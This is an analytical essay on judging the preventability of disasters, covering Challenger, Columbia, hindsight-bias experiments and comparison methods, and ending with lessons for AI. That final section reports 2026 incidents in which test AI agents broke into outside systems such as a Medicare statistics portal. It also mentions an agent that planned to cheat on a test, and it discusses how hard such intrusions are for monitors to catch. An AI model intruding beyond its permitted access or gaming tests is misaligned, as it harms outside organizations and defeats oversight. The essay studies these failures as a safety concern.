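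Later writers often use the phrase for people deviating from rules, which is closer to misconduct than Vaughan's sense, in which the O-rings deviated from what engineers expected. AIChE's *Self evaluation tool*, written for chemical engineers, applies it to engineering or operating limits that people have "consciously violated" without bad results. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes departures from safety protocols that become ingrained. The difference matters when judging neglect, because people who knowingly break a safety limit have recognized the warning, while those who have redefined the limit may no longer see one.

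Vaughan's account is convincing up to the spring of 1985 but less so afterwards. Mulloy called the April damage "a new and significant event" that his team did not understand. It exceeded the limit Thiokol had calculated, and he considered it serious enough to impose a launch constraint. It's hard to call that signal weak or routine, although it came from the nozzle joint and Mulloy had an explanation for it. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but Aldrich's office apparently never heard of this one. Reporting it would have brought the problem to someone who had not spent three years getting used to it.

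### The flights without damage

During the teleconference, people compared only the flights on which hot gas had affected the rings. In *Challenger*, Cherry reprints the introduction to a 1989 article in which the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley discuss this mistake. Seven flights had damage in the field joints. Plotted by temperature, they form a rough U, with the most damage at 53°F, the next most at 75°F and less in between. The plot omits the 16 flights without damage, all of which took place in warmer weather, so anyone looking at it could reasonably conclude that temperature made little difference.

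| Joint temperature | Flights inspected | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 |

The question was how often damage occurred at each temperature, and calculating that rate requires counting the undamaged flights too. The Rogers Commission counted 20 warm flights, but that figure must include one whose boosters were lost at sea.

If temperature made no difference, the probability that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones is

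(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (23 × 22 × 21 × 20) ≈ 0.4%

The stronger leak test can't explain this difference. All four cold flights came after NASA had raised the test pressure, so the fairest comparison is with the 11 warm flights that had the same test. Only two of those 11 had damage. Such a split would still occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley fitted a curve to data from the 23 flights and extended it to 31°F, the temperature of *Challenger*'s joints. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic field joint failure was at least 13%. For a launch at 60°F, their estimate was about 2%, which is still high. Both figures are uncertain. The launch was 22 degrees colder than any in the data, and no field joint had yet failed completely, so the statisticians had to estimate how damage would lead to disaster. They also knew the outcome, but they didn't need it to pick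 temperature from the possible causes, because Thiokol's engineers had already done so on January 27.

*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarizes the commission as finding that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. An analysis that nobody carried out before the launch can only support the charge that they should have known. Nobody at the teleconference believed that the risk was 13%, so they did not knowingly launch at that risk. Whether they should have known it depends on whether the data and the method were available to them and whether they had a reason to look.

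It is reasonable to expect NASA and Thiokol to have found the link between cold and damage. They had inspected the boosters, the comparison takes only simple arithmetic, and Thiokol had suspected the cold for almost a year. Someone would have had to work out the joint temperature for each undamaged flight. That was perhaps too much work for one evening, but not for a task force that had been running since August. It would be harsher to expect the 13% estimate, which required statistical methods that NASA distrusted. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes the agency's former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, as saying that "Statistics don't count for anything". This distrust explains why nobody did the analysis, but NASA had chosen its methods and could have chosen others.

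### Columbia

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch and struck the left wing. When the shuttle returned on February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the vehicle broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

NASA had known about falling foam since the first shuttle flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the design did not allow the tank to shed any debris, yet after *Columbia*'s first mission in 1981 technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. Engineers said that if they had expected so much debris, they would have had difficulty clearing the shuttle to fly. Five years later, Aldrich cited a contractor's worries about foam to the Rogers Commission as an example of how well the program managed risk.

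Human Factors 101's *Space Shuttle Columbia* quotes a passage in which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board said it believed that each safe landing made foam seem more like an inevitable nuisance. The board found "a pattern of acceptance" and wrote that NASA lacked sufficient engineering justification for it. This is close to Vaughan's theory of *Challenger* but doesn't independently support it, because Vaughan wrote most of the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents.

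In 1988, NASA's head of mission safety and several astronauts were concerned about the tiles in the shuttle's heat shield, according to *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, by a risk analyst who studied the shuttle. But the foam in 2003 hit the front edge of the wing, which was made of carbon panels, not tiles. Two decades of tile repairs had taught engineers little about how foam would affect those panels. The general hazard was well known, but the particular way it destroyed *Columbia* was not fully understood before the flight.

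Photo analysts found the strike the day after launch and sent a report and video clips around NASA. They could not see how badly it had damaged the wing, so one of them asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. The request went to Wayne Hale, a manager who knew how to get such pictures from the military. CAIB counted three separate requests for images and at least eight other "missed opportunities" to discover the damage. NASA's managers did not pursue the requests, and nobody took the pictures.

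The three requests for images of Columbia in orbit are much better evidence of neglect than the eight missed opportunities, because they came from people who were worried enough to ask without knowing the outcome. The board listed the missed opportunities after the accident, and it could probably have made a similar list for many flights that landed safely.

### How many hazards NASA had accepted

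Yudkowsky argued that *Challenger*'s managers had accepted many other hazards that looked equally severe. The *Columbia* board's figures roughly indicate how many. By 2003 the shuttle had more than 4,000 critical items whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill its crew, and NASA had granted waivers for more than 3,200 of them. Over 113 flights, two accepted hazards killed a crew, or about one for every 1,600 waivers.

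The ratio is crude, because NASA revised its list after *Challenger* and a foam strike doesn't correspond neatly to a single item on it. Still, it shows why a waiver alone could not have been much of a warning. If the two disasters had been equally likely to come from any of 3,200 hazards, each hazard would have had about a 1 in 180,000 chance of destroying the shuttle on a given flight. An inquiry may find a signed waiver for the part that failed, but thousands of parts that did not fail had waivers too.

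But the people at the teleconference knew much more than that the joint had a waiver. Hot gas had reached the field joints on seven of 23 flights. A primary ring in another joint had failed to seal, a task force was looking for a new design, and the manufacturer had just advised against launching. The relevant base rate is how often hazards with a record like that led to disaster. No one appears to have counted such hazards, but there can't have been anything like 3,200. Acting on every hazard as severe as the O-rings would therefore have been much cheaper than Yudkowsky's argument suggests.

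Foam was also among the smaller group of hazards that had repeatedly damaged the shuttle in flight. Its history was more reassuring than that of the O-rings, because the shuttle had landed safely despite foam strikes for 22 years, and nobody had told managers before the launch that this flight was unusually dangerous. In response to these failures of judgment, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted an independent technical authority to control all waivers. That would help if the authority prioritized waivers by evidence of damage, since it would have little time for any of them if it gave all 3,200 equal attention.

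### The six claims applied

Whether known precautions could have prevented each disaster depends on the precaution considered. The main ones for *Challenger* are waiting for warmer weather and fixing the joint during 1985, and the most promising one for *Columbia* is photographing the wing.

| Claim | Waiting for warmer weather | Fixing the joint in 1985 | Photographing the wing |
|---|---|---|---|
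| Someone understood the hazard | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| A warning reached someone able to act | Yes, at Marshall | Yes, at headquarters | Yes |
| The warning stood out | Yes | Yes, from June | To the engineers who asked |
| A remedy existed | Yes | Only stopgaps, or grounding | Yes for pictures, uncertain for a rescue |
| It would have worked | Very probably, for that flight | Uncertain for stopgaps | Only if a rescue succeeded |
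| It was worth its cost | Yes | Yes for stopgaps, arguable for grounding | Yes |

A delay was worth its cost even if the cold added little danger. If the shuttle and its crew are valued at $2 billion and the cold raised the risk of losing them by only 0.1 percentage points, the Hand formula justifies spending up to $2 million to avoid that added risk. NASA was used to paying for delays and had just postponed the launch by a day because of crosswinds. Mulloy's complaint about waiting until April was a reasonable objection to a permanent rule against launching below 53°F, but Thiokol had at first suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon. NASA could have waited for a warmer day and argued about the rule later.

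The loss of *Challenger* was an adoption failure, and the charge of neglect against the managers at Marshall doesn't depend on hindsight. Even if they didn't believe the seal would fail, they had reason to wait, because the people who built it had serious doubts and a delay would have done little harm. Moore and Aldrich never heard the objection, so the familiar story that NASA's leaders ignored the engineers is wrong. There is also no good evidence that Mulloy or Lund thought they were gambling with the crew's lives.

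Whether NASA and Thiokol should have fixed the joint sooner is harder to judge. In August 1985, Thompson recommended thicker shims and larger O-rings as quick ways to reduce the risk, and NASA and Thiokol can fairly be blamed for moving slowly. But he expected some of the lasting repairs to take several years. Stopping all flights until then would have prevented the accident, just as refusing every prisoner a pass would have kept Bowles in jail. The commission called for corrective action before the next flight without showing that a repair could have been ready by then.

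Whether the *Columbia* deaths were preventable depends on what NASA could have done after seeing the damage. A study for the board concluded that another shuttle, *Atlantis*, might have rescued the crew if managers had recognized the danger early in the flight and rushed its preparation, accepting considerable risk. If there was a 1% chance that the strike had been dangerous and a 30% chance that a rescue would work, then at $10 million for each of the seven crew members, pictures of the damage were worth about $210,000 (0.01 × 0.3 × $70 million). That seems ample to cover the cost of pointing an existing military telescope or satellite at the shuttle. The managers were wrong not to ask for the pictures, even if the crew would have died anyway.

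## Ways to test a claim of preventability

Everyone who judges the *Challenger* launch today knows how the flight ended, and telling people to disregard an outcome seems to do little good. In Kamin and Rachlinski's bridge experiment, the judge reminded one trial group that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways the event could have gone differently. The city's lawyer asked them to picture an operator sitting in a booth all winter, watching for floods. In this group, 56.0% (14 of 25) found the city negligent, compared with 57.7% in the ordinary trial group. With groups this small, the true effect could be anything from a drop of nearly 30 percentage points to a rise of about 25, so this result alone doesn't prove that such instructions are useless.

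Gordon (2014) reviews other experiments with similar results in the master's thesis *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field*, and reports that warning people about the bias did not reduce it. Neither did paying them for accuracy, telling them they would have to answer for their judgments, giving them feedback and another try, or having them decide as a group.

Inquiries nevertheless rely on warnings about hindsight bias. *Accounting for hindsight bias* (Kerin, 2016) quotes Anthony Hidden, who investigated the Clapham Junction rail crash in London. Hidden wrote that almost any decision can look worse in "the misleading light of hindsight" and that critics should constantly remember this. He was right, but the experiments give little reason to think that remembering this is enough to prevent the bias.

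### What reduces the bias

Kamin and Rachlinski noticed that in the experiments where thinking about other outcomes had helped, participants had to state their reasons or list facts, while their own participants only had to imagine them. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues (1988) gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses and told some of them which one was correct. Giving reasons for the other diagnoses reduced the bias. Gordon calls this the most consistently successful measure of its type but adds that it does not remove the bias entirely, so the paper's title is an overstatement.

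An inquiry could easily adopt the method. Before blaming the FAA for the Paris crash, for example, its members could write down why someone in 1972 might have expected the DC-10's doors to hold. The list would include the regular inspections and the manufacturer's planned modification. These reasons are easy to overlook once one knows that the plane crashed, though they don't excuse the FAA.

*Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* reports ten experiments in which Markus Kneer and Izabela Skoczen compare several remedies. In the main story, a strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river that flooded two years earlier. This year she spends the money meant for flood barriers on new kitchens. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other a flood kills a worker and his two children. The table gives the flood's effect (d) on ratings of her negligence and blame.

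| What participants saw | Negligence | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| One ending | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Both endings side by side, for two farmers | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| One ending, after estimating the risk without it | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Both endings, with one marked as true | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| One ending, plus an expert's estimate of a 5% risk | 0.28 | 0.38 |

When people judged two farmers who differed only in their luck, more than 60% rated them equally negligent, and more than 60% rated them equally to blame. Most participants therefore seem to think that the flood should not affect these judgments. But in the replication of the bypass study, nearly everyone said that the outcome should count. The results may differ because one study asked about blame and the other about the quality of a decision. People may also endorse a principle in general but drop it when they see two otherwise identical cases.

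Writing out the other ending worked much better than the bridge judge's request to imagine one. People may find it easier to take a dry season seriously when someone has described it. Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the ending made no statistically significant difference, which is disappointing because it seems the most natural remedy.

For judgments of negligence, Kneer and Skoczen's data are too imprecise to support their conclusion that the expert's figure cancels out hindsight bias. With 169 participants and an observed d of 0.28, the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.6, so the expert may have changed little. Where the figure does bring the two groups' judgments together, it may do so only because both groups trust the same expert. In a real case the expert would also know about the flood, and the anesthesiologists who reviewed injuries for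 Caplan and colleagues showed that expertise does not prevent hindsight bias.

### Misjudging, or answering a different question

*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) reports an experiment in which 90 people read short scenarios with two possible results. In one, scientists treated a hurricane with a chemical that might strengthen or weaken it. Participants learned the result of one scenario and estimated how likely it had been, answering as if they did not know it. Their average estimate was 58.85%. They then saw the same scenario without the result and were asked not to use what they had just read. The average fell to 49.22%, very close to the 49.83% for scenarios whose results they had not yet learned.

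If learning a result permanently changed how people understood a scenario, they should not have been able to ignore the result once it was removed from the page. Salmen and colleagues suggest that when an experimenter puts the result on the page, people assume they are supposed to use it, even if the instructions tell them not to. Part of the bias would then come from answering a different question, roughly "How likely does this look, given everything here?" Once the result is removed, people understand that the experimenter wants an estimate that ignores it, and they can give one.

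This result calls for caution for two reasons. Participants had read beforehand how foresight and hindsight answers usually differ, so they knew which way to correct. And with only two possible results, the correct answer was close to 50%, which is also what people tend to say when they want to appear ignorant. Someone who answers 50% by default would look unbiased in this experiment but would greatly overestimate the risk of a disaster with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000. The experiment should be repeated with unlikely events.

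If people do answer a different question from the one they were asked, they don't seem to do it knowingly. When participants rated whether each of their answers was more like foresight or hindsight, the ratings did not match the answers they had given. Switching questions also can't easily explain the study of Nixon's trips, in which people had to recall a number they had written down themselves. Some of the bias is probably real misjudgment, and some is a misunderstanding of the task. A jury that answers the wrong question treats the defendant unfairly in either case, but a misunderstanding is easier to fix than a misjudgment.

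Two weeks later, 64 of the participants gave foresight estimates for both scenarios again. Their estimates averaged 54.22% for the scenario they had last judged without the result in front of them, and 63.16% for the one they had last judged with it. People's most recent answer seems to influence their later ones, so an inquiry should ask its members for a foresight estimate early, on a sheet that does not mention the disaster, before they spend months repeating a hindsight estimate.

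### Keeping the outcome from the reviewers

The surest way to keep reviewers from using the outcome is to withhold it. In a blind review, someone outside the panel removes everything written after the decision from the file. The panel should also receive similar files from cases that ended well, because reviewers who see only one file will guess that something went wrong. If they criticize the decision that preceded the disaster much more often than the others, the criticism doesn't depend on hindsight. If they criticize nearly all the decisions, either the whole profession is careless or the reviewers expect too much.

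*A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) used a related design with doctors in England and Wales. The researchers based a case on a published investigation into a homicide and presented it to focus groups with one of three endings: a suicide, a homicide or no harm. Such discussions can show how reviewers use an ending in their reasoning, but not how much it affects their verdict. Caplan's experiment suggests the effect could be large.

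Kerin, who directs a safety center at IChemE, wants to withhold the outcome in training too. She points out that accident reports usually start with it. The cover of the CSB's report on Texas City has the number of dead and a photograph of the wreckage, so a reader immediately begins to second-guess the operators. Her center has produced video case studies that disguise a real accident and typically stop three times for the audience to make a decision. The videos include irrelevant information and pressure over money or deadlines, because the people in the real event had to deal with both. The audience learns which accident it was only after the last decision.

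Kerin reports that participants often make the same decisions as the people in the real event. If that is right, it is good evidence of local rationality, but when she wrote, she had no measurements of how well the method works. The designers also know how the event ended, and they choose what to include and where to stop for a decision. Participants can tell from a stop that the moment matters, which the people in the real event may not have realized.

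Gordon describes a similar exercise in the Israeli army. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, and many Israelis still blame the surprise on a gross intelligence failure. Trainee intelligence officers receive disguised versions of the reports available before the war and estimate the likelihood of an attack. According to Gordon, they fail to predict it year after year. She heard this from colleagues who served in the intelligence corps, so the evidence is anecdotal. A precaution could also have been worthwhile even if the trainees fail to predict the war. Trainees who put the chance of an attack at 15% have not predicted one, but 15% might well be enough to justify calling up reserves. The exercise would be more informative if the instructors recorded the probabilities.

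### Using what people wrote beforehand

Investigators who know the outcome can still rely on documents dated before the event. Fischhoff has suggested that historians may be less prone to hindsight bias because their training makes them work from such sources. Gordon knew of no direct test of this, but she cites two studies in which people who saw the notes they had made before learning an outcome recalled their earlier estimates with less bias. These studies give the idea some support, but the notes may have helped only because they reminded people of their estimates, and investigators read notes written by others.

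Gordon also cites an experiment in which a longer description of an event produced more hindsight bias than a short one, perhaps because it offered more material for explaining the outcome. The way an inquiry selects its documents may therefore matter more than their number. An inquiry that asks for everything that reached a particular manager in the month before the accident, not just everything about the part that failed, will see the warning among the other things that manager had to read.

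Regulations and professional customs of the time are also evidence from before the event. Courts sometimes ask whether a defendant complied with them, which spares the court from estimating a probability afterwards. But Gordon notes that medical guidelines seldom fit a particular patient exactly. An entire industry can also share a mistaken assumption, as fuel depot operators did before Buncefield.

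Oeberst and colleagues measured hindsight bias by comparing versions of Wikipedia articles written before and after various events, and found it mainly in articles about disasters. In a follow-up, *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias*, Oeberst, von der Beck and Cress (2020) found that the articles were less biased than individuals. Group discussion did not reduce the bias in the laboratory, so the articles' advantage may come from Wikipedia's rules on sources or from old text that survives later edits. An inquiry may likewise be less biased than its members would be alone, but it examines only disasters, so it may still be biased.

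An inquiry could make the same comparison between its own draft and the last safety review before the accident. The draft should contain more about the hazard, because people have learned about it since. The inquiry could then question any passages that present this new knowledge as something people already had at the time.

### Comparing organizations with and without a disaster

Even if investigators read a company's files without bias, they still need to know how unusual the files are. Suppose researchers search the records of organizations that had a disaster and of similar ones that did not. They find a written warning that nobody acted on at 95% of the first group and 80% of the second. The ratio is

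0.95 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.2

Finding such a warning therefore multiplies the odds that an organization is in the disaster group by only about 1.2. It would multiply the odds of neglect by the same amount if every organization that had a disaster had been neglectful and every other one careful. Under that assumption, investigators who thought neglect 50% likely before opening the files should raise their estimate to about 54%.

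Both groups will contain a mix of careful and neglectful organizations, but this need not change the result much. Suppose 10 of every 100 organizations without a disaster are neglectful. At most 10 of the 80 that had ignored a warning are then neglectful, so at least 70 of the 90 careful organizations (78%) had ignored one too. Even if every neglectful organization has an ignored warning in its files, finding one multiplies the odds of neglect by at most 1 ÷ 0.78, or about 1.3.

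With these figures, finding no warning would be more informative than finding one. Only 5% of the disaster group have no warning, compared with 20% of the others, so finding none cuts the odds to a quarter of what they were (0.05 ÷ 0.20). If we assume for simplicity that the groups match neglect and care exactly, an estimate of 50% should fall to 20%.

The multiplier is small because a warning that nobody acted on could turn up in almost any large organization. A more specific finding may be much stronger evidence. Suppose that the responsible engineer had warned about the part that later failed at 40% of organizations with a disaster, and about a comparable part at only 5% of the others. The ratio is then 8, and an estimate of 50% should rise to about 89%. Thiokol's first recommendation on the night before the *Challenger* launch was at least this specific. But investigators have to settle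 the description of the warning before they search the comparison group, because any warning can be made to look unique if it is described in enough detail.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley made this kind of comparison with space shuttle flights instead of organizations. They showed that cold was a strong sign of trouble by including the flights without O-ring damage. Temperatures are easier to compare than warnings, however, because a thermometer reading doesn't depend on how hard anyone looks for it.

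Searching one group more thoroughly than the other could easily ruin the comparison. Suppose that 95% of organizations in both groups have ignored a written warning. Investigators with legal powers spend a year on each disaster and find all of these warnings, while researchers spend a week at each of the other organizations and find half. The recorded rates will be 95% and 47.5%, so an ignored warning will seem to double the odds of disaster even though it is equally common in both groups.

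### Practical limits

Writing down reasons for other outcomes takes little effort, but a short list is safer than a long one. In an experiment that Gordon describes, people who had to list many alternatives showed more bias, probably because the difficulty of finding them made other outcomes seem unlikely. In another experiment, the method did not help professional judges who were evaluating auditors. That is only one result, but it matters here because judges often lead inquiries.

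Blind review suits hospitals, which have many similar cases that the reviewers have never heard of. It is almost impossible for a famous disaster. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that even in an ordinary lawsuit, jurors asked to decide on negligence before hearing the outcome, as has been proposed, would guess from the trial itself that something went wrong. Disguising the case can help, but it may remove facts that mattered. For example, an analyst in 1973 knew that the troops were Egyptian and what Egypt had done before.

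The comparison test needs about 75 organizations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 95% and 80%. Researchers could probably find that many hospitals or chemical plants, but not that many space agencies. An inquiry's legal powers also usually cover only the organization that had the accident, and its competitors have strong reasons to withhold their records. A regulator that already inspects all of them could make the comparison much more easily.

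Documents from before the event are often the only way to test a claim that a single large disaster was preventable. But if inquiries treat every unanswered memorandum as proof of neglect, managers will learn to discourage memoranda, and the next inquiry will have less evidence. Recording the reasons for not acting on a warning would help both careful managers and later investigators. A dated note giving the estimated risk, the cost of the remedy and the other problems that needed the money would let an inquiry check the decision against the Hand formula without guessing what anyone thought.

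## Lessons for AI from past disasters and from the incidents of 2026

Researchers who want AI companies to learn from past disasters have to judge why those disasters happened. If most happened because people didn't adopt known precautions, AI companies should mainly use the precautions that already exist. If most happened because people didn't understand the hazards, the companies should put more effort into finding hazards that nobody yet understands.

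In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a score for how well a model sorts cases), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) lean toward blaming disasters on a failure to adopt known precautions. Their abstract lists Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima, Bhopal and *Challenger*, and says the hazards "were well-known beforehand but not acted upon". They attribute the inaction to social, political and economic causes, which they also see in AI companies.

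They draw six lessons, which they call "unlearned":

| Lesson | Disasters cited | How it appears in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | *Challenger*, Three Mile Island | Companies treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Bad incentives | Boeing 737 MAX | Companies reward releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Permanent rush | Chernobyl, the submarine USS *Scorpion* | Companies race each other and ship test versions that others come to rely on |
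| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | Managers sideline research on harms |
| Safe parts don't make a safe system | Chernobyl, many cybersecurity incidents | Filters and guard models take the place of overseeing the whole system |
| Kicking the can | An Uber test car, Air France 447, Chernobyl | Developers shift responsibility to users and contractors |

The lesson about bad news does require that someone knew of the hazard. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test showing that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, then changed the assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank. The test was specific and came from the bank's own staff, so it is strong evidence of a known hazard, much like the NTSB's letter about the DC-10.

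The lesson about safe parts holds even if nobody saw the hazard, because it concerns accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact in a harmful way. Kroll and colleagues also describe a model used to choose which American patients should get extra care. Its developers used the past cost of a patient's care to measure how ill the patient was. Black patients had spent less on the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were worried about bias but didn't foresee that it would take this form.

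Haste is harmful whether or not anyone has seen the hazard, because people need time to repair known faults and notice new ones. Slowing down is therefore a general precaution, like the emergency service in the example of the 50 dangers. But some of the evidence for this is weak. The US Navy cut safety work from an overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion* to get it back into service sooner, and it sank in 1968. Nobody has established why, so the missing work may have had nothing to do with it.

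Shifting responsibility is also a mistake regardless of what anyone foresaw. A hospital that expects a nurse to catch a chatbot's errors has to give the nurse enough information to catch them, whatever those errors are.

Kroll and colleagues write that the preconditions of disaster are common in the technology industry. If so, an inquiry will find them at almost any AI company that has an accident. As the comparison test showed, finding them is poor evidence that the company was worse than its competitors. Chernobyl illustrates three of the six lessons, which may be because so much went wrong there or because almost any famous disaster can be made to fit such a list.

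### Two versions of *Challenger*

Kroll and colleagues describe *Challenger* in two ways. In their table, they list it as a case of poor risk perception, in which NASA lost its understanding of the safe temperature range. In a later passage on dissent, they write that a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching below the temperatures the rockets were designed for, but that pressure at NASA and Thiokol kept the warnings from prevailing. NASA needed better analysis if it misunderstood the risk, but it needed to give engineers more power if it understood the risk and gave in to pressure.

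Vaughan's findings fit the first version much better, since she rejected the story that managers knowingly overrode their engineers. For the second version, Kroll and colleagues cite a 2012 book co-written by Allan McDonald, the Thiokol representative who had argued for a delay. He was there, but he was writing long after events had proved him right.

Neither version quite fits the record. The 53°F limit came from the coldest earlier flight, not from the design. Nobody had yet worked out the safe range, so NASA could not have lost an understanding of it.

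Their advice is still good. They want dissenters to have protected channels and real influence, and organizations to agree beforehand which concerns will stop a project. A rule postponing any launch the manufacturer objected to would have delayed *Challenger*, whatever each manager believed about the O-rings. They also warn that appointing an official critic isn't enough. In experiments, a devil's advocate had little effect when the rest of the group saw the dissent as a formality.

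Large technology companies already make agreements of this kind about outages. In site reliability engineering, managers set an "error budget", the amount of failure they will accept before they hold back new features. If a service has to work 99.9% of the time, its budget for a 30-day month is about 43 minutes (0.1% of 43,200 minutes). Managers can often override the limit, but they then have to accept a written review. Anyone who later judges a failure can use a standard that was set before it happened. This method suits failures that happen often enough to count. For rare disasters, an AI company would have to count some earlier sign of trouble, such as attempts by its agents to leave a test environment.

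### Where Kroll and colleagues reject the missing precaution

In the body of their article, Kroll and colleagues contradict their abstract, or at least qualify it heavily. They call the belief that accidents result from a failure to take necessary precautions "tempting" but oversimplified. They write that many accidents happen when everything works as intended, and that we should generally assume the people involved acted in good faith on the information they had. Following Perrow, they add that designers who had foreseen the dangerous behavior would probably have removed it.

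Both statements can be true if people knew of the general hazard but not of the particular way it would cause a disaster, as with the foam that struck *Columbia*. But in that case "well-known" is too strong. Kroll and colleagues write only that "some" people in scattered teams knew of the risk, even for *Challenger*.

One recommended method is STAMP, developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Engineers first define the losses they want to avoid, then map which people and components control which others and what feedback each one gets. They search the map for states that could lead to a loss, and redesign the system to remove those states or add controls. They can do this before any accident, so hindsight doesn't affect it.

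STAMP does not use probabilities, which Leveson considers unknowable, so it can't show whether a precaution was worth taking. Kroll and colleagues also hold that a system that causes harm is unsafe however well it performs. That is a reasonable definition of safety, but it doesn't work as a test of neglect, because anyone whose system caused an accident would count as negligent.

### Two opposite errors

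If inquiries blame too many disasters on failures to adopt known precautions, those precautions will look more effective than they are. Suppose an industry has had 20 accidents, and known precautions would have prevented 14 of them. Influenced by hindsight, inquiries put the number at 18. A regulator who believes them will expect full compliance to leave 2 of every 20 accidents, when it would leave 6. The regulator will probably spend too much on inspections and too little on looking for unknown hazards. Companies may see compliance as all that safety requires, which can turn safety documents into what Kroll and colleagues, quoting an earlier writer, call "expensive but meaningless rituals".

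If inquiries make the opposite mistake and find that known precautions would have prevented only 6 of the 20 accidents, they will excuse 8 that companies could have prevented. Developers who ignored written advice will be able to say that nobody could have known, and the regulator may pay for research while companies leave old faults unrepaired.

The best argument for emphasizing the adoption of known precautions is that AI companies, like other organizations, have managers, deadlines and software, and fail in familiar ways. Kroll and colleagues point out that surprising behavior in complex software is not new. Known precautions can also reduce harm immediately, whereas research may take years.

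The best argument for emphasizing knowledge gaps is that developers often can't tell how a change in training will affect a model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company later wrote that several changes "which had looked beneficial individually" might have combined to cause this. The cause wasn't obvious to OpenAI even though it had all the relevant documents and complete access to the model.

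A list of lessons from past accidents also leaves out any hazard that has not yet caused one. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about hypothetical future AI and prefer to study harms that are already happening. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reply in effect that humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards. If such a catastrophe is possible, someone has to look for the hazard before it causes an accident. Grey and Segerie list both corporate indifference to known risks and the unpredictability of new capabilities among the factors that make AI risks worse, which seems right. How much each factor matters probably differs from one hazard to another, so it would be a mistake for the whole field to emphasize only one.

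A premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and writes down the reasons, can help with both kinds of failure. People think of causes more easily when they treat a failure as certain, an effect that distorts inquiries but is useful here. They may mention a known fault that everyone had avoided discussing, or think of a new one. They will also think of many failures that would never happen, so someone still has to decide which ones are worth spending money to prevent.

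### The agents that went beyond their tests

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing got into the computer systems of outside organizations, including the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian government health portal. Anthropic attributed its cases to misconfigured tests, which implies that the company knew how to configure the tests properly and had meant to. Such a case is an adoption failure, but it may not be neglect, because the people in charge may believe that a barrier is in place when it is not, as with the DC-10's missing support plate. Whether they were careless depends mostly on whether they should have checked.

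The Australian case has an unusually full public record, partly because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages on November 23. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. On June 19, Australian time, it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

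Some researchers understood the general hazard beforehand. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent whose unintended changes made a user's computer unusable, and lists excessive access to tools as a possible cause of incidents. It also cites research in which an OpenAI agent planned, in its written reasoning, to cheat on a test. Neither the paper nor that research predicted that an agent with a harmless research task would break into a government website. Because the agent that planned to cheat was OpenAI's own, the warning very probably reached the company, but the people who ran the later tests may not have thought it applied to them.

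It is harder to say whether any sign of the breach stood out in June. OpenAI found the breach in a review of what the company called "billions" of training and evaluation runs. Suppose there were 1 billion runs, and that in 1,000 of them an agent broke into something. A monitor that caught 99% of those and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the others would raise 990 true alarms and about 1 million false ones. The evidence was in OpenAI's logs for almost two months, but it would have been very hard to find until the company knew what to look for, which it did after the attack on Hugging Face in July. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the Australian breaches during the review that followed that attack.

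Cutting the agent off from the internet would certainly have worked, but the agent needed the internet to do its research. Like refusing every prisoner a pass, this remedy would have prevented the harm by giving up the benefit too. OpenAI could instead have let the agent use only stored copies of public pages, though this would have made the test somewhat less realistic.

Another remedy was live monitoring, which OpenAI added later. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee on October 6 that an alarm now goes off if a model in training uses the internet in a way it isn't meant to. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the monitoring had allowed the company to warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. So monitoring probably shortens the delay in warning victims, but there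 is less reason to think it prevents intrusions, since this hack still happened.

The new monitoring shows that the remedy was feasible by October, and it was probably feasible in June, but that doesn't mean OpenAI was careless to do without it. American courts generally do not accept repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, partly because defendants might otherwise delay repairs.

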